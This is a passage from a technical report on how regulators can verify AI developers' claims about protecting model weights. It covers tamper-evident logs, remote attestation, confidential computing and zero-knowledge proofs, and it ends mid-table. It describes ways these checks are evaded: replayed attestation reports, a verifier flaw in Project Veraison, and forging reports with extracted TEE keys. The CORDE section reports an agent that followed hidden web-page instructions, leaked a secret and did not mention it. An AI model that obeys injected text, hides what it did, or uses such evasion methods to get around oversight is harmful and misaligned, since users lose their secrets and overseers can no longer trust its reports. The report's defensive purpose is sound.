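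SCITT does not check whether a statement is true. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable". A developer that registers a false statement can't later deny having made it, but this helps only if someone discovers that the statement was false.

### From an intact log to a true history

A developer with a tamper-evident log may be tempted to argue that because the log is intact, the history in it is true. The argument needs four premises:

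1. The software recorded every event.
2. Each record was true when the software wrote it.
3. Nobody changed a record before the developer committed to it by sending out a digest.
4. Nobody changed a record afterwards.

The digests support only the fourth. The first fails if an administrator copies the files directly from the disk or switches logging off for an hour. It also fails for innocent reasons, such as a full disk. Numbering the records doesn't help, because an unrecorded event never gets a number.

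Missing records can leave an investigation unresolved even when nobody has tampered with the logs. After the intrusion at CISA, the Department of Homeland Security initially couldn't rule out that the intruder had taken data, because the old system gave it too little visibility. A tamper-evident log of the same few events would have been no more helpful.

The second premise fails if one person approves a request twice with a borrowed password, or if someone has altered the software so that it always writes "two approvals". Otsuka and colleagues note that records are only as trustworthy as the environment that produces them. Remote attestation, in which hardware signs a report of what a machine has loaded, can help to show which software wrote the log, but it can't show who typed the password.

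The third premise holds better the more often the developer sends a digest. If the developer sends one each day at midnight, an engineer who reads the weights alone at 00:10 has almost 24 hours to change the record. With hourly digests he has at most an hour, and if the storage system waits for an outside log to confirm each request, he has practically no time.

An intact log is still useful because a developer that wanted to falsify its March records would have had to do so in March, before it knew which records anyone would ask for. That is much harder to do well than altering them after a regulator takes an interest, and it needs the cooperation of people who may not yet see any reason to lie.

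### Logs for confidential AI systems

Two designs from 2026 combine such logs with confidential AI services, which run a model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, so the service provider can't read customers' prompts. But an AI agent often has to send some of a customer's information out of the TEE, for example to search the web.

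Shiina and colleagues built and tested CORDE, a system that requires an agent's software to log information before sending it. The software submits the exact contents, the recipient and the reason to a log in a separate trusted execution environment (TEE), and sends the information only after the log confirms that it has stored the record. The customer can later read the records and check that they are numbered without gaps up to a total that the log has signed.

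CORDE handles split views without relying on witnesses. The log creates its own secret key inside its TEE, and the AI service is tied to the log that holds that key. Before sending any data, the customer checks which log the service is tied to, and later accepts only records signed by that log.

In one demonstration, a customer gave an agent an invented secret and told the agent not to share it. The customer then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained hidden instructions to send the secret to another address, and the agent followed them without mentioning this in its answer. The log recorded the outgoing request, including the secret, but didn't stop the leak.

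The researchers also ran 723 tasks and compared the log with a separate record on the receiving side. All 13,402 requests matched one to one. Because the second record didn't come from the log, this comparison could reveal requests missing from the log. When the researchers made the log fail on purpose, the software withheld the corresponding requests. Logging added 0.44% to the average time for a task, and the log could store nearly 880 records a second. At that rate, logging a year's 12,000 reads of the weights would take about 14 seconds.

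The system's designers ran the tests themselves, and they say the tests are not a formal proof of security. Customers still have to trust the makers of the hardware, and either review the software themselves or trust someone who has. A crash that destroys too many copies of the log can make the records permanently unreadable, and customers may be unable to tell an accident from sabotage. A regulator that adopted such a system would need a rule for these crashes, because a developer with something to hide could cause one deliberately.

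*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026), by contrast, is only a proposal and reports no working system or measurements. It considers a public agency that uses AI to help score grant applications and wants to keep its scoring rules secret. For each application, a TEE would sign a bundle of hashes covering the application, the model, the rules and the result. The agency would store the bundle in a log like those of Certificate Transparency. It would also publish a commitment to the approved model and rules in advance, so that it couldn't change them retroactively. Bicakci stresses that the bundle would not show that the evaluation was fair.

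Neither design records access to model weights. CORDE's rule of recording first and releasing afterwards would probably work for weights, since engineers would barely notice the average delay of 43 milliseconds measured in the tests. But the weights would also have to be stored where people can reach them only through software that follows the rule.

### Support for parts C and D

Part C is the claim that each read of the weights needs two people's approval. A tamper-evident log lets a regulator open a random sample of the read records and know that nobody has changed them since the developer sent the digest. If the storage system releases nothing until the log confirms the request, the sample is drawn from every read made through that system. A checker still has to look for other ways to reach the files and find out whether two recorded approvals came from two people.

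The log helps more with part D, the claim that every exception last year was recorded and reviewed, because it fixes the order of events. A developer that sees an inspector searching for exceptions can no longer add missing reviews without the regulator noticing. The review of a March exception has to be covered by a digest that the regulator received soon after March. If the review first appears in November, the regulator can see that the developer wrote it, or at least recorded it, eight months late.

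The log won't show an exception that nobody recorded, so the regulator is more likely to hear of it from the developer's staff.

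## Remote attestation of system configurations

A log is only as reliable as the software that writes it, so a checker also needs to know what the servers are running. Part B of the claim about the weights is that every listed machine runs the approved configuration.

In remote attestation, hardware that a server's administrator can't easily reprogram signs a report of what the server has loaded. A checker elsewhere then compares the report with what the server should have loaded. A configuration report from an ordinary program on the server would be less trustworthy, because an administrator who had altered the server could alter that program too.

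### Measured boot

When a server powers on, its firmware starts a small program called the bootloader, which starts the kernel, the core of the operating system. In a measured boot, each program hashes the next one before starting it. That hash is the next program's measurement.

*Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) contrasts measured boot with secure boot, in which the machine checks the manufacturer's signature on each component and halts if any signature is invalid. Measured boot only records what ran, and somebody else has to judge the record.

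The record usually sits in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with registers that software can't simply overwrite. Software can only extend a register, which the chip does as follows:

new = H(old ‖ measurement)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The chip joins the register's old value to the measurement, hashes the result and stores the hash as the register's new value. A hash chain uses the same calculation, but the chip holds the latest digest instead of a disk that an administrator can edit.

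Suppose an engineer replaces the approved bootloader with one that switches off a security check in the kernel. The table again uses invented, shortened digests.

| Step | Approved measurement | Register | Measurement after the change | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0000 | none | 0000 |
| Firmware | a1f0 | 3c9d | a1f0 | 3c9d |
| Bootloader | 77e2 | b418 | 90cb | 5e07 |
| Kernel | 2d66 | e93a | 2d66 | 61f4 |

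The kernel file is the same in both cases, but the register ends at 61f4 instead of e93a. The altered bootloader measures the kernel, so it could supply a false measurement of it. But it can't remove its own measurement, because the firmware recorded that before the bootloader ran. To bring the register back to e93a, the bootloader would need a false measurement that gives that value when joined to 5e07 and hashed with SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to find one.

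The final value shows that something changed but not what, so the machine also keeps an ordinary list of the measurements. If a checker recomputes the register from the list and gets 61f4, the list matches the register, and the checker can see from the list that the bootloader changed.

No earlier program measures the first one, so the checker has to trust it. Manufacturers typically put it in read-only memory. The chip can't check the first program because it only records the values other components give it. If the first program reports false values, all the later measurements could be false too.

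### The challenge and the roles

To obtain a report, the checker sends the machine a long random number, called a nonce. The TPM signs the register values and the nonce with a key it holds. The checker then confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the nonce is the one just sent, and that the register values match the reference values, which are the measurements the approved configuration should produce.

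*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) tests remote attestation with a software imitation of a TPM and a simple checking program. The program accepted an unmodified system, flagged a system with one changed measurement, and rejected an old report presented in answer to a new challenge. The experiment shows that the procedure works, but it can't show how well a real TPM protects its key.

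*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, IETF RFC 9334) gives standard names to the participants in remote attestation. One organisation can play several roles.

| Role | What it does | Who might play it for part B |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | Each of the developer's servers |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester's hardware reports accurately | The chip's manufacturer |
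| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | An expert who has examined the approved configuration |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the reference values and signs a result | An independent assessor |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The regulator |

How much a match shows depends heavily on the reference value provider. The developer is the obvious candidate because it wrote the configuration, but then a match shows only that the servers run whatever the developer labeled as approved. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) points out that if the software is secret, the verifier can confirm only that "something with this digest" is running. An expert could solve this by reading the source code and settings in a sealed review, building the software there and computing the reference values. There are also ways to prove some properties of software that no outsider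 has read.

### A result without the configuration

The regulator doesn't need to see the evidence. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, each server sends its evidence to the verifier, which returns a signed result that the server can show to others. The result can be as short as "complies" or "does not comply". The regulator needs only the verifier's public key to check the signature, just as a border guard accepts a passport without asking for a birth certificate.

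RFC 9334 also describes a background-check model, in which the server gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. This would be a poor choice for a regulator that wants to avoid holding attack-relevant details, because the regulator, as the relying party, would receive the evidence.

The evidence is worth protecting even though it consists largely of hashes. An attacker who steals a report can compare it with the hashes of published software to learn which version each server runs and which known weaknesses it has. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a report of weak firmware helps an attacker target attacks more precisely, and that reference values can reveal a system's defenses.

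The verifier still sees everything, so the developer has to trust it like any other intermediary. Before sending evidence, the developer can ask the verifier to attest to the software it is running. If the developer has inspected that software and found that it keeps no copies, an attestation report that matches it gives some assurance that the verifier won't keep the evidence.

A verifier can also have flaws, since it has to read complicated files from the party it is checking, in a different format for each make of processor. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) warns that in existing verifiers, a bug in the code for one format can compromise the results for all of them. A dishonest developer could exploit such a bug with a specially prepared report. TrustMee runs the code for each format in an isolated environment, which added less than 3 milliseconds per check for AMD's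 format when the host computer handled the cryptography. But isolation doesn't guarantee that the code for a format interprets its own reports correctly.

### Virtual machines and files loaded later

A server often runs several virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own operating systems. In a confidential virtual machine, a TEE isolates the virtual machine from the rest of the server, including the software that manages it. AMD and Intel make processors that support this. The processor hashes the virtual machine's initial memory at launch and includes the hash in a signed report.

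This launch measurement covers only the starting state, and a virtual machine may load thousands of other files in the following weeks. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes files as the system accesses them. It adds each file's location and hash to a log and extends a protected register with the entry, so a verifier can detect later changes to the log. Imamura describes how the verifier can then apply a rule to each entry. For example, the verifier might accept any of five approved versions of a program and reject a library with a known severe weakness.

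File measurement helps with a problem from sealed review, where someone could weaken an approval system by changing "2" to "1" in a settings file without touching the program. If IMA measures that file, the change produces a different hash. But IMA measures only the files its policy selects, and a policy that covers only programs would miss the settings. The verifier therefore has to check the policy as well as the log.

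Many companies also package their programs in containers, which bundle a program with the files it needs. Imamura explains how a report can cover containers too. The verifier first checks the launch measurement to confirm the virtual machine includes the software that enforces a list of permitted containers. It then checks the hash of the list, and finally the hashes of the containers on it.

AI models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), which a report about the main processor doesn't cover. NVIDIA's H100 can extend the protection to the GPU's memory, but *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) notes that the H100 depends on a trusted main processor for the integrity of the whole system. The verifier therefore has to combine evidence about several chips to assess one AI server. It could also learn which model the server runs if the server's software hashes the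 weights as it loads them and includes the hash in the server's report.

### Apple's published measurements

Apple has built a large service around attestation. In June 2024 it announced Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI models for tasks too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company records measurements of all the service's software in a public tamper-evident log. A user's device encrypts its request so that only servers whose measurements match a release in the log can read it.

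If an engineer installed unlisted software on a server, users' devices would automatically refuse to send that server any data, without anyone having to review a report. Apple also left out remote-control tools and general-purpose logging, and its servers accept only code that Apple has signed, so an administrator has fewer ways to change a server after it has started.

Researchers can examine the software itself. Apple promised to publish every release within 90 days of adding it to the log, or sooner if the relevant software updates come out first. Its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for listing the releases, checking the log's consistency and running a release on a Mac. But a device may rely on a release for weeks before any outsider can inspect it.

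Users also have to trust Apple in several roles, because it runs the servers, designs the chips that sign the reports and supplies the reference values. The account of the design comes from Apple, which wrote it before the service launched.

An AI developer that wants to keep its approval system secret can't publish the software as Apple does. It could instead publish only the measurements and let an expert read the software in a sealed room. Outsiders would then know when the configuration changed but not how. Even knowing the timing might help an attacker slightly, since a server that hasn't changed for eight months has probably missed some security patches.

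### Approved systems that are still insecure

If all 400 listed machines return reports that match the reference values, a regulator can conclude that each machine loaded the approved components when it last measured them, but not that the machines are secure.

The approved configuration may itself be insecure. If it lets every engineer read the backups, a machine that allows this will still match. Imamura cites Sadeghi and Stüble's 2004 point that a program's hash identifies the program but doesn't guarantee anything about its behaviour. An expert therefore still has to judge the configuration.

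Approved software may also contain an undiscovered flaw. Discovering the flaw does not change the software's hash, so the reports keep matching until the verifier changes its reference values. Once the flaw is known, attestation lets the verifier identify within minutes which machines still run the flawed version. Without it, the developer would have to rely on its own inventory, which may be wrong.

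A machine can also change after it has measured itself. An attacker can take over a running program in memory without altering a file, and neither the boot measurements nor IMA would record the attack. A newly signed report can also contain old measurements. If a server started 200 days ago, today's report contains boot measurements from that day. Birkholz and colleagues add that a machine's state can always change immediately after it produces a report, so a verifier can only decide how old a report it will accept.

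Frequent, unpredictable challenges reduce this problem for changes that do affect the measurements. Suppose someone restarts a server with altered software for one hour every night. A challenge at a random time of day has a 1 in 24 chance of falling within that hour. Over 30 days, one such challenge a day has about a 72% chance of doing so at least once, and 24 independent challenges a day are practically certain to. The verifier must also set a short deadline for answers, or the server could restart with the approved software before replying.

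### Replayed reports and the gap in Project Veraison

A developer could record one good report in January and send it again every day for the rest of the year. The signature would be genuine and the registers would match. Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways for a verifier to detect this:

| Method | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | The attester includes the signed time | It needs a trustworthy clock, which many TEEs lack |
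| Nonce | The verifier sends a random number for the attester to sign | The verifier has to keep track of each number it sends |
| Epoch identifier | A third party regularly sends both sides a new identifier to include | Both sides depend on the third party, and messages may cross when the identifier changes |

A regulator checking a few hundred servers could easily use nonces. But a nonce is useful only if the verifier checks that the number in the report matches the one it sent, and in 2026 a researcher found widely available verifier software that skipped this check.

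Project Veraison provides an open-source verifier for many kinds of hardware. In *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, Sokolov (2026) sent reports from an emulated TPM to this verifier. The verifier issued a new random number for each session, but its module for one type of TPM report checked only the signature and the registers, not the number. An old report therefore still received the verdict "affirming", the standard term for a pass. The signed result also repeated the new number, which made it look as though the verifier had checked it.

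Sokolov then read the code of five Veraison modules. The two for TPMs lacked the comparison, while the three for other hardware had it. He repaired the module he had tested by adding one line of code and a rule that compares the two numbers. After the repair, a report passed in its own session but failed when he replayed it in a new one.

Sokolov told the project about the gap on 28 June 2026. On 10 July a contributor proposed a change that passes the report's number to the rules and tests for replayed reports, and a maintainer approved it. The change did not include Sokolov's rule, so an organisation that runs the verifier should make sure its own rules compare the numbers.

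The finding has several limits. Sokolov, the sole author, tested only one module end to end and found the problem in the second by reading its code. The modules are reference examples, and he doesn't report finding the gap in any commercial service. He used an imitation TPM, but this matters little because the missing comparison is in the verifier.

A regulator can guard against similar gaps by testing the verifier before relying on it. The regulator could submit an old report, a report with one changed component and a report with a damaged signature, and check that the verifier rejects all three. These tests would take an afternoon, and submitting an old report would have exposed the gap in Veraison.

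### Machines that do not report

A verifier can easily notice if one of the 400 listed machines fails to answer. The machine may be broken, or someone may have switched off its reports before changing the software. The verifier can't tell which, so it should count a missing answer as a deviation unless the developer can show that the machine was broken, for example with a repair record and the faulty part.

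Attestation can't reveal a copy of the weights on an unlisted machine, because nobody expects a report from that machine. Part A, the claim that every copy is on a listed machine, therefore needs other evidence.

An unaltered server can also reply in place of an altered one if the verifier accepts a report from any genuine chip. The verifier should therefore keep a list of 400 chips, each with its own key, and an inspector should confirm on site which chip is in which machine.

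A more ambitious remedy is to make the weights unusable on machines that don't report. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer that stores an encrypted AI model on its customers' devices and releases the key only to devices that pass attestation. A developer could do the same with its own servers. If someone copied the encrypted weights to an unlisted server, that server would not receive the key.

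Releasing decryption keys only to systems that pass attestation protects the weights better than having somebody read a report afterwards. But the developer runs the service that releases the keys, so a regulator has to find out whether anyone can bypass it. The weights are also unencrypted during training, so anyone who copies them then doesn't need a key.

### When the developer owns the hardware

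Attestation usually protects someone who doesn't control a machine against someone who does. A hospital might use it to send patient records to a cloud company's server without trusting the company's administrators. When a regulator checks an AI developer, the regulator is in the hospital's position. The developer may have the servers in its own building, where it can open them, attach equipment and take as long as it likes.

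Birkholz and colleagues write that a device's owner must often be prevented from extracting or modifying the keys that sign the evidence, and that physical possession allows a number of attacks. A verifier may therefore trust a device on its own premises but not one that belongs to somebody else.

Many analyses of attestation leave physical attacks aside. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues assume that nobody can make the hardware sign false measurements. Sokolov and Imamura exclude physical attacks from their security arguments, though Imamura discusses the consequences separately. The assumption is reasonable for studying a verifier's software, but a regulator's main question is whether it holds.

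There is now good reason to doubt that TEEs keep their signing keys secret. According to Imamura, an attack called TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access can use equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the keys that current TEEs use to sign their reports. Anyone who has such a key can forge a correctly signed report that contains the approved measurements and the verifier's random number, whatever the server is really running. The verifier can't distinguish the forged report from a genuine one by examining it.

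For a large AI company, $1,000 is a trivial sum. The main obstacles to fraud are that someone has to decide to commit it, employees have to carry it out, and one of them might tell the regulator. The manufacturer can revoke trust in a vulnerable version of its hardware and firmware, after which reports from that version fail verification. This helps if an update fixes the weakness, but a developer could still exploit one that the manufacturer doesn't know about or can't fix.

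How much this matters depends on whom the regulator distrusts. Suppose the company is honest, but one administrator secretly changes a server's software from home. He can't physically open the server, so the change will almost certainly show up in its next report. If the management wants to deceive the regulator, however, it can send a technician to the server with the necessary equipment. Attestation alone is therefore fairly good evidence that employees haven't tampered with a server remotely, but weak evidence that the company hasn't tampered with it.

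Attestation is more useful for the claim about the weights than it would be for a claim about the company's honesty, because the claim about the weights concerns a single employee. But that employee could be a technician working alone in the server hall, so the developer would have to require two people to be present whenever someone opens a server that can read the weights.

### Hosting, seals and inspection

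One defense against physical attacks is to house the machines in a third party's building. Imamura recommends this for the computers that issue certificates about secret software. The host should be neutral, with no reason to forge certificates for the developer or steal the developer's secrets, and he suggests that a cloud company might qualify.

A developer could similarly run its most sensitive servers at a cloud company and agree never to enter the building, which would make it much harder for its staff to extract a key. But the host may be an investor in the developer or a competitor, and so not neutral. The host's technicians would also have physical access to the machines that hold the weights, so the arrangement reduces the risk that the developer deceives the regulator but gives more people a chance to steal the weights.

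If the servers stay with the developer, inspectors can seal the cases so that opening one leaves visible damage. They have to apply the seals before the developer is alone with the machines, preferably at the factory, because a key extracted before a case is sealed still works afterwards.

Inspectors also have to check every seal, because a sample would probably miss a single opened server. Checking all 400 at two minutes each takes just over 13 hours, which is manageable once or twice a year. When a server breaks, someone has to open it to replace parts. An inspector could attend each repair, or the developer could set broken servers aside until the next inspection.

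Apple both seals and inspects its Private Cloud Compute servers. Its threat model includes a sophisticated attacker with physical access who can defeat some of the hardware's protections. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components at the factory, seals the server and activates a switch that detects tampering. When the server reaches the data centre, several teams check it again while an observer from outside the company monitors the process. Users' devices require a certificate that the server receives only after these checks.

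Apple designed these steps mainly to catch intruders and tampering by suppliers. They are less convincing as a safeguard against cheating by the company that carries them out, although the outside observer helps. When the party under suspicion is an AI developer, the regulator or its assessor should compare the images and apply the seals.

Another of Apple's defences works poorly for model weights. Apple spreads users' requests among its servers so that an attacker who compromises one server can read only a small share of the requests and can't choose whose. But an attacker who compromises a single server holding a full copy of the weights would get the entire model.

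Seals and inspection seem the most practical safeguard against forgery for servers that a developer owns, and outside hosting is better where a neutral host exists. Neither makes forgery impossible, but a dishonest developer would have to deceive or bribe an inspector as well as buy the equipment, which is considerably harder for 400 machines over several years.

### Acceptance by regulators

It is uncertain whether any regulator accepts attestation reports as evidence of compliance. In a May 2026 survey, Forough and colleagues found that neither the research on confidential computing nor regulatory guidance specifies a standard bundle of evidence for this purpose. Their survey concerns AI agents and discusses the EU AI Act and DORA's financial rules. A regulator could still accept a report in an individual case without publishing a standard.

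Companies appear to expect confidential computing to help them with regulators. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 study by the market research firm IDC in which 77% of organisations named compliance with DORA as a reason for adopting the technology. The figure does not show whether supervisors were satisfied with it.

The technical formats are only partly ready. The IETF published a standard format for attestation evidence in 2025, but the vocabulary for a verifier's verdict was still a draft when Sokolov wrote in the summer of 2026. The draft defines four grades: none, affirming, warning and contraindicated. A regulator would have to decide what to do about a "warning", which might mean anything from an outdated library to an altered approval program.

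Forough and colleagues suggest that a company may need to show which model, software and hardware handled the regulated data, which parts of the process the attested boundary covered, and whether old evidence could have invalidated the result. For part B, a regulator would also want to know who computed the reference values, which machines failed to respond, and when someone outside the company last inspected the hardware. The developer can provide all of these facts without disclosing its configuration.

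### Support for part B

Attestation supports part B better than any other technique for checking what the listed machines run. A checker who reads configurations by hand has to draw a sample, whereas a verifier can challenge all 400 machines every hour. That produces about 3.5 million reports a year, which the verifier can summarize for the regulator on a single page. Hourly reports also support the claim that the machines ran the approved configuration all year, though only for the parts of the configuration that are measured.

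The regulator should expect that page to be specific. A well-supported result might read: "Each of the 400 listed machines reported the approved configuration at every hourly challenge in 2026, except for 31 missed answers, which are accounted for in the repair records. An expert approved by the regulator computed the reference values. Inspectors checked every seal in March and September." An insurer could reasonably rely on this for part B, and an attacker would learn little from it beyond the number of machines.

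Without the last sentence, the result would still be good evidence that no employee had changed the servers remotely, but much weaker evidence that the developer itself was telling the truth.

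## Proofs that disclose a verdict and not the system

When a server attests to secret software, the regulator must rely on the developer, or on an expert who has read the code, to know what the reported hash represents. Property-based attestation lets a server prove that its software has a stated property, such as releasing the weights only after two approvals, without identifying the exact software.

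In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, Sadeghi and Stüble (2004) proposed attesting to a platform's properties because they saw three problems with reporting hashes. A checker can't analyse every version of every operating system, so he will probably accept a few common ones and reject the rest. The report also reveals exactly what a machine runs, which makes an attack easier. And each update changes the hash, even if the property stays the same.

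In their basic solution, a third party that both sides trust examines a configuration and signs a certificate saying that it has the property. The machine then proves that its configuration has a valid certificate, without revealing the configuration. *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation* (Chen, Landfermann and colleagues, 2006) later provided a protocol for this. But the third party still has to examine the software, so it is an intermediary like any other. Imamura points out that the certificate proves that the third party signed it, not that the third party inspected anything.

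### A program as the examiner

Imamura proposes replacing the third party with software. One tool builds the secret source code into a working program, and another runs published checks on the same code. Both run inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which signs a certificate of what they did. He calls the first process an attestable build, an idea from 2025, and the second an attestable audit, his own addition.

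Suppose a developer wants to show that its approval program passes certain checks. The procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer runs the source code through the builder and the auditor. The build certificate links the hash of the source code to the measurement of the finished program. The audit certificate links the same source hash to the results of the checks.
2. The developer installs the finished program on its servers.
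3. It sends both certificates to the verifier.
4. A server reports the measurement of the program it is running.
5. The verifier confirms that the genuine builder produced the build certificate.
6. It confirms that the genuine auditor produced the audit certificate.
7. It checks that the hashes in the two certificates and the server's report match.

The last step might look like this, with invented, shortened digests:

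| Document | Source code | Build settings | Finished program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build certificate | 4be1 | 90d3 | c27a | |
| Audit certificate | 4be1 | 90d3 | | All checks passed |
| Server's report | | | c27a | |

If the servers ran a version with an "emergency" option that skips the second approval, their reports would show a measurement other than c27a. If the developer built a different version from the harmless one that was audited, the two source hashes would differ. The verifier can detect both kinds of cheating without seeing the code.

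The build doesn't have to be reproducible, because the certificate records which program a particular build produced. Such a certificate might have spared the examiners of Huawei's equipment years of work, though Huawei would have had to get its untidy build process running inside a TEE.

The builder and the auditor can't be secret, even though the code they process is, because the verifier needs to compute their measurements itself and outsiders need to be able to check whether the build tool has been doctored. The certificates don't cover software that the program loads from elsewhere when it runs. If the approval program uses a shared library on the server, someone could change the library without changing the program, so the server's report has to cover the library too.

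Imamura built only part of this system. His prototype checks a Python program's syntax and runs Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for security problems. The prototype runs inside Intel SGX, an older kind of TEE that protects a single program rather than a whole virtual machine, and produces a signed report containing the hash of the result and the code's digest. It doesn't include the builder or the seven-step check, and Imamura gives no running time or cost. He argues that a TEE slows a computation only by a constant factor. This is plausible for a tool like Bandit, but the prototype shows only that such a certificate can be produced.

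### Hiding the model and the test from each other

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) gives cost figures for a similar system, designed to let an auditor test a secret AI model with secret questions. The developer doesn't want the auditor to have the weights, and the auditor doesn't want the developer to see the questions and train the model to answer them.

Both sides first check an attestation report from the TEE, then send the TEE their encrypted material. The TEE runs the test, publishes one overall result and signs a statement linking that result to the hashes of the model and the test. The auditor shares the questions only with the regulator, and the company that owns the computer sees neither the questions nor the weights. A customer who later uses the model can get a signed statement that the answer came from the model that received that result.

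The researchers tested this with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The TEE they used couldn't protect a GPU, so they ran the model on a CPU. They also stored its weights at lower precision to save memory.

| | Inside the TEE | On an unprotected GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens (words or parts of words) per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Time for 100,000 tokens | About 15 hours | About 8 minutes |
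| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on a test of general knowledge | 51.4% | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues state that the system costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but the prices in their paper give a ratio of about 48. The lower figure matches the cost of an ordinary processor without a TEE. Most of the extra cost therefore comes from doing without a GPU, though the TEE itself roughly doubles the price. The researchers expect that a version using GPUs with built-in protection could cost as little as five times the normal price, but they hadn't built one.

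These drawbacks matter less for checking an approval program, because a code analyser like Bandit doesn't need a GPU. A more serious problem is that everyone has to trust the TEE's maker. The researchers suggest running the same test on several makes of TEE, so that each relying party can choose which make to trust. But the weights would then be in several TEEs, and a flaw in any one could leak them.

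### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof system is sound if a cheating prover has practically no chance of proving a false statement.

A small example shows how this is possible. If you divide 2^7 by 23, the remainder is 13. Suppose the verifier knows the 13, and the prover wants to show that she knows the exponent, 7, without revealing it.

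1. The prover picks a random number, say 4, and sends the remainder of 2^4 divided by 23, which is 16.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge from 0 to 10, say 3.
3. The prover computes 4 + 3 × 7 = 25 and sends the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 3. (She can divide by 11 because the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps.)
4. The verifier checks that 2^3 and 16 × 13^3 leave the same remainder when divided by 23. Both leave 8.

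Someone who doesn't know the power can prepare a first message that works for only one challenge, so he has a 1 in 11 chance of passing one round and about a 1 in 26 billion chance of passing ten. The verifier learns nothing about the 7, because he could have written an equally convincing record himself by choosing the challenge and the answer first and then working out a first message to fit them. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can find the secret by trying every power.

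The same idea works for much larger statements, such as "I ran this program on a secret file and got this result." *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) explains that the prover must express the program as a fixed network of additions and multiplications. The verifier can then check a short proof in milliseconds, even if the computation took hours.

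A developer could therefore prove that a secret file of access records, whose hash the regulator already holds, contains two approvals for each of the 12,000 reads. It could compute the proof on its own machines instead of a neutral host's, because extracting a key from a chip wouldn't help it forge a proof. The regulator wouldn't have to trust Intel, AMD or an auditor.

The regulator still has to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof. Some efficient proof systems also need several parties to generate the starting values together, and the regulator has to trust that they didn't all conspire. Translating a program into a network of additions and multiplications can also introduce errors. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* describes the traditional method, in which people design the network by hand for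 each use, as error-prone. If the network leaves out a rule of the original program, a valid proof may concern the wrong computation.

### Proving the result of an analysis

*Zero Knowledge Static Program Analysis* (Fang, Darais and colleagues, 2021) showed that a developer can prove the result of a static analysis without revealing the program. Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. One kind, taint analysis, traces whether data from one place can reach another, for example whether the weights can reach the network without passing through the approval check.

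*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) does the same for model checking, which proves that a system obeys a rule in every situation, or state, it could get into. A system with ten on-off switches, for example, has up to 1,024 states. "Model" here means a simplified description of a system, not an AI model.

| What the researchers proved | Size of the secret system | Time to prove | Time to check |
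|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a control flow analysis, which traces the order in which code can run | 2,000 lines | 29 minutes | 1.4 milliseconds |
| Result of a taint analysis | 12,800 lines | 7 minutes | 66 seconds |
| A device asking for a network address never waits forever | About 2 million states | 25 minutes | 3 minutes |

The first two rows use different proof systems, so they don't show that longer programs are faster to prove. The taint analysis proof was 282 kilobytes, while the other proof was only 128 bytes.

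These times are practical, but the programs are small. An approval system with 300,000 lines of code would be 23 times as long as the largest program in the table. The proof would take under three hours if the time grew in proportion to the length, which isn't guaranteed. A developer might do better to put the rule for releasing the weights in a separate program of a few thousand lines, which would also be easier for people to check.

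Berrang and colleagues tested two methods of model checking. The first works for any system with a finite number of states, but it handled only about 4,000 states in two hours. The second handled 2 million, but the developer has to describe the system with simple linear rules. The computation it needs depends on the number of conditions to prove rather than the number of states, and it ran out of memory on a system with only about 1,200 states that shares time among five programs.

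The property being proved can also reveal secrets. Berrang and colleagues warn that if a system's public specification describes it completely, anyone can reconstruct the system, however good the cryptography is. They regard finding safe specifications as an open problem. For example, the rule "no read without two approvals" reveals little, but a thief who learns the rule "no transfer above 50 gigabytes without an alarm" would know to keep each transfer below that size.

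Imamura thinks zero-knowledge proofs are currently too slow for building software, testing it with many inputs, or having an AI model review it. He is comparing them with his own proposal, but the sizes in the table support his view. For now, a regulator probably has to choose between a small check that needs no trusted hardware and a large check that does.

Zero-knowledge proofs can also be used to refute a developer's security claims. *Cheesecloth* (2023) describes a way to prove that a program has a vulnerability without revealing the vulnerability or how to trigger it. A researcher who found a flaw in a widely used program that guards a developer's weights could prove to the regulator that the flaw exists, without leaving anything in the regulator's files that would help a thief exploit it. This method suits resistance claims because a single working attack refutes them.

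### Computing on several parties' secrets

A regulator may want to know how often a control fails across the industry, while each developer wants to keep its own failure rate secret. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result from their private data without revealing that data to one another or anyone else.

Suppose three developers had 3, 5 and 1 failures of two-person approval last year. Each splits its count into three random-looking numbers whose sum ends in that count, written as three digits (003 for the first developer). It keeps one of these numbers and sends one to each of the other two developers.

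| | Part for A | Part for B | Part for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's 3 failures | 412 | 877 | 714 |
| B's 5 failures | 230 | 161 | 614 |
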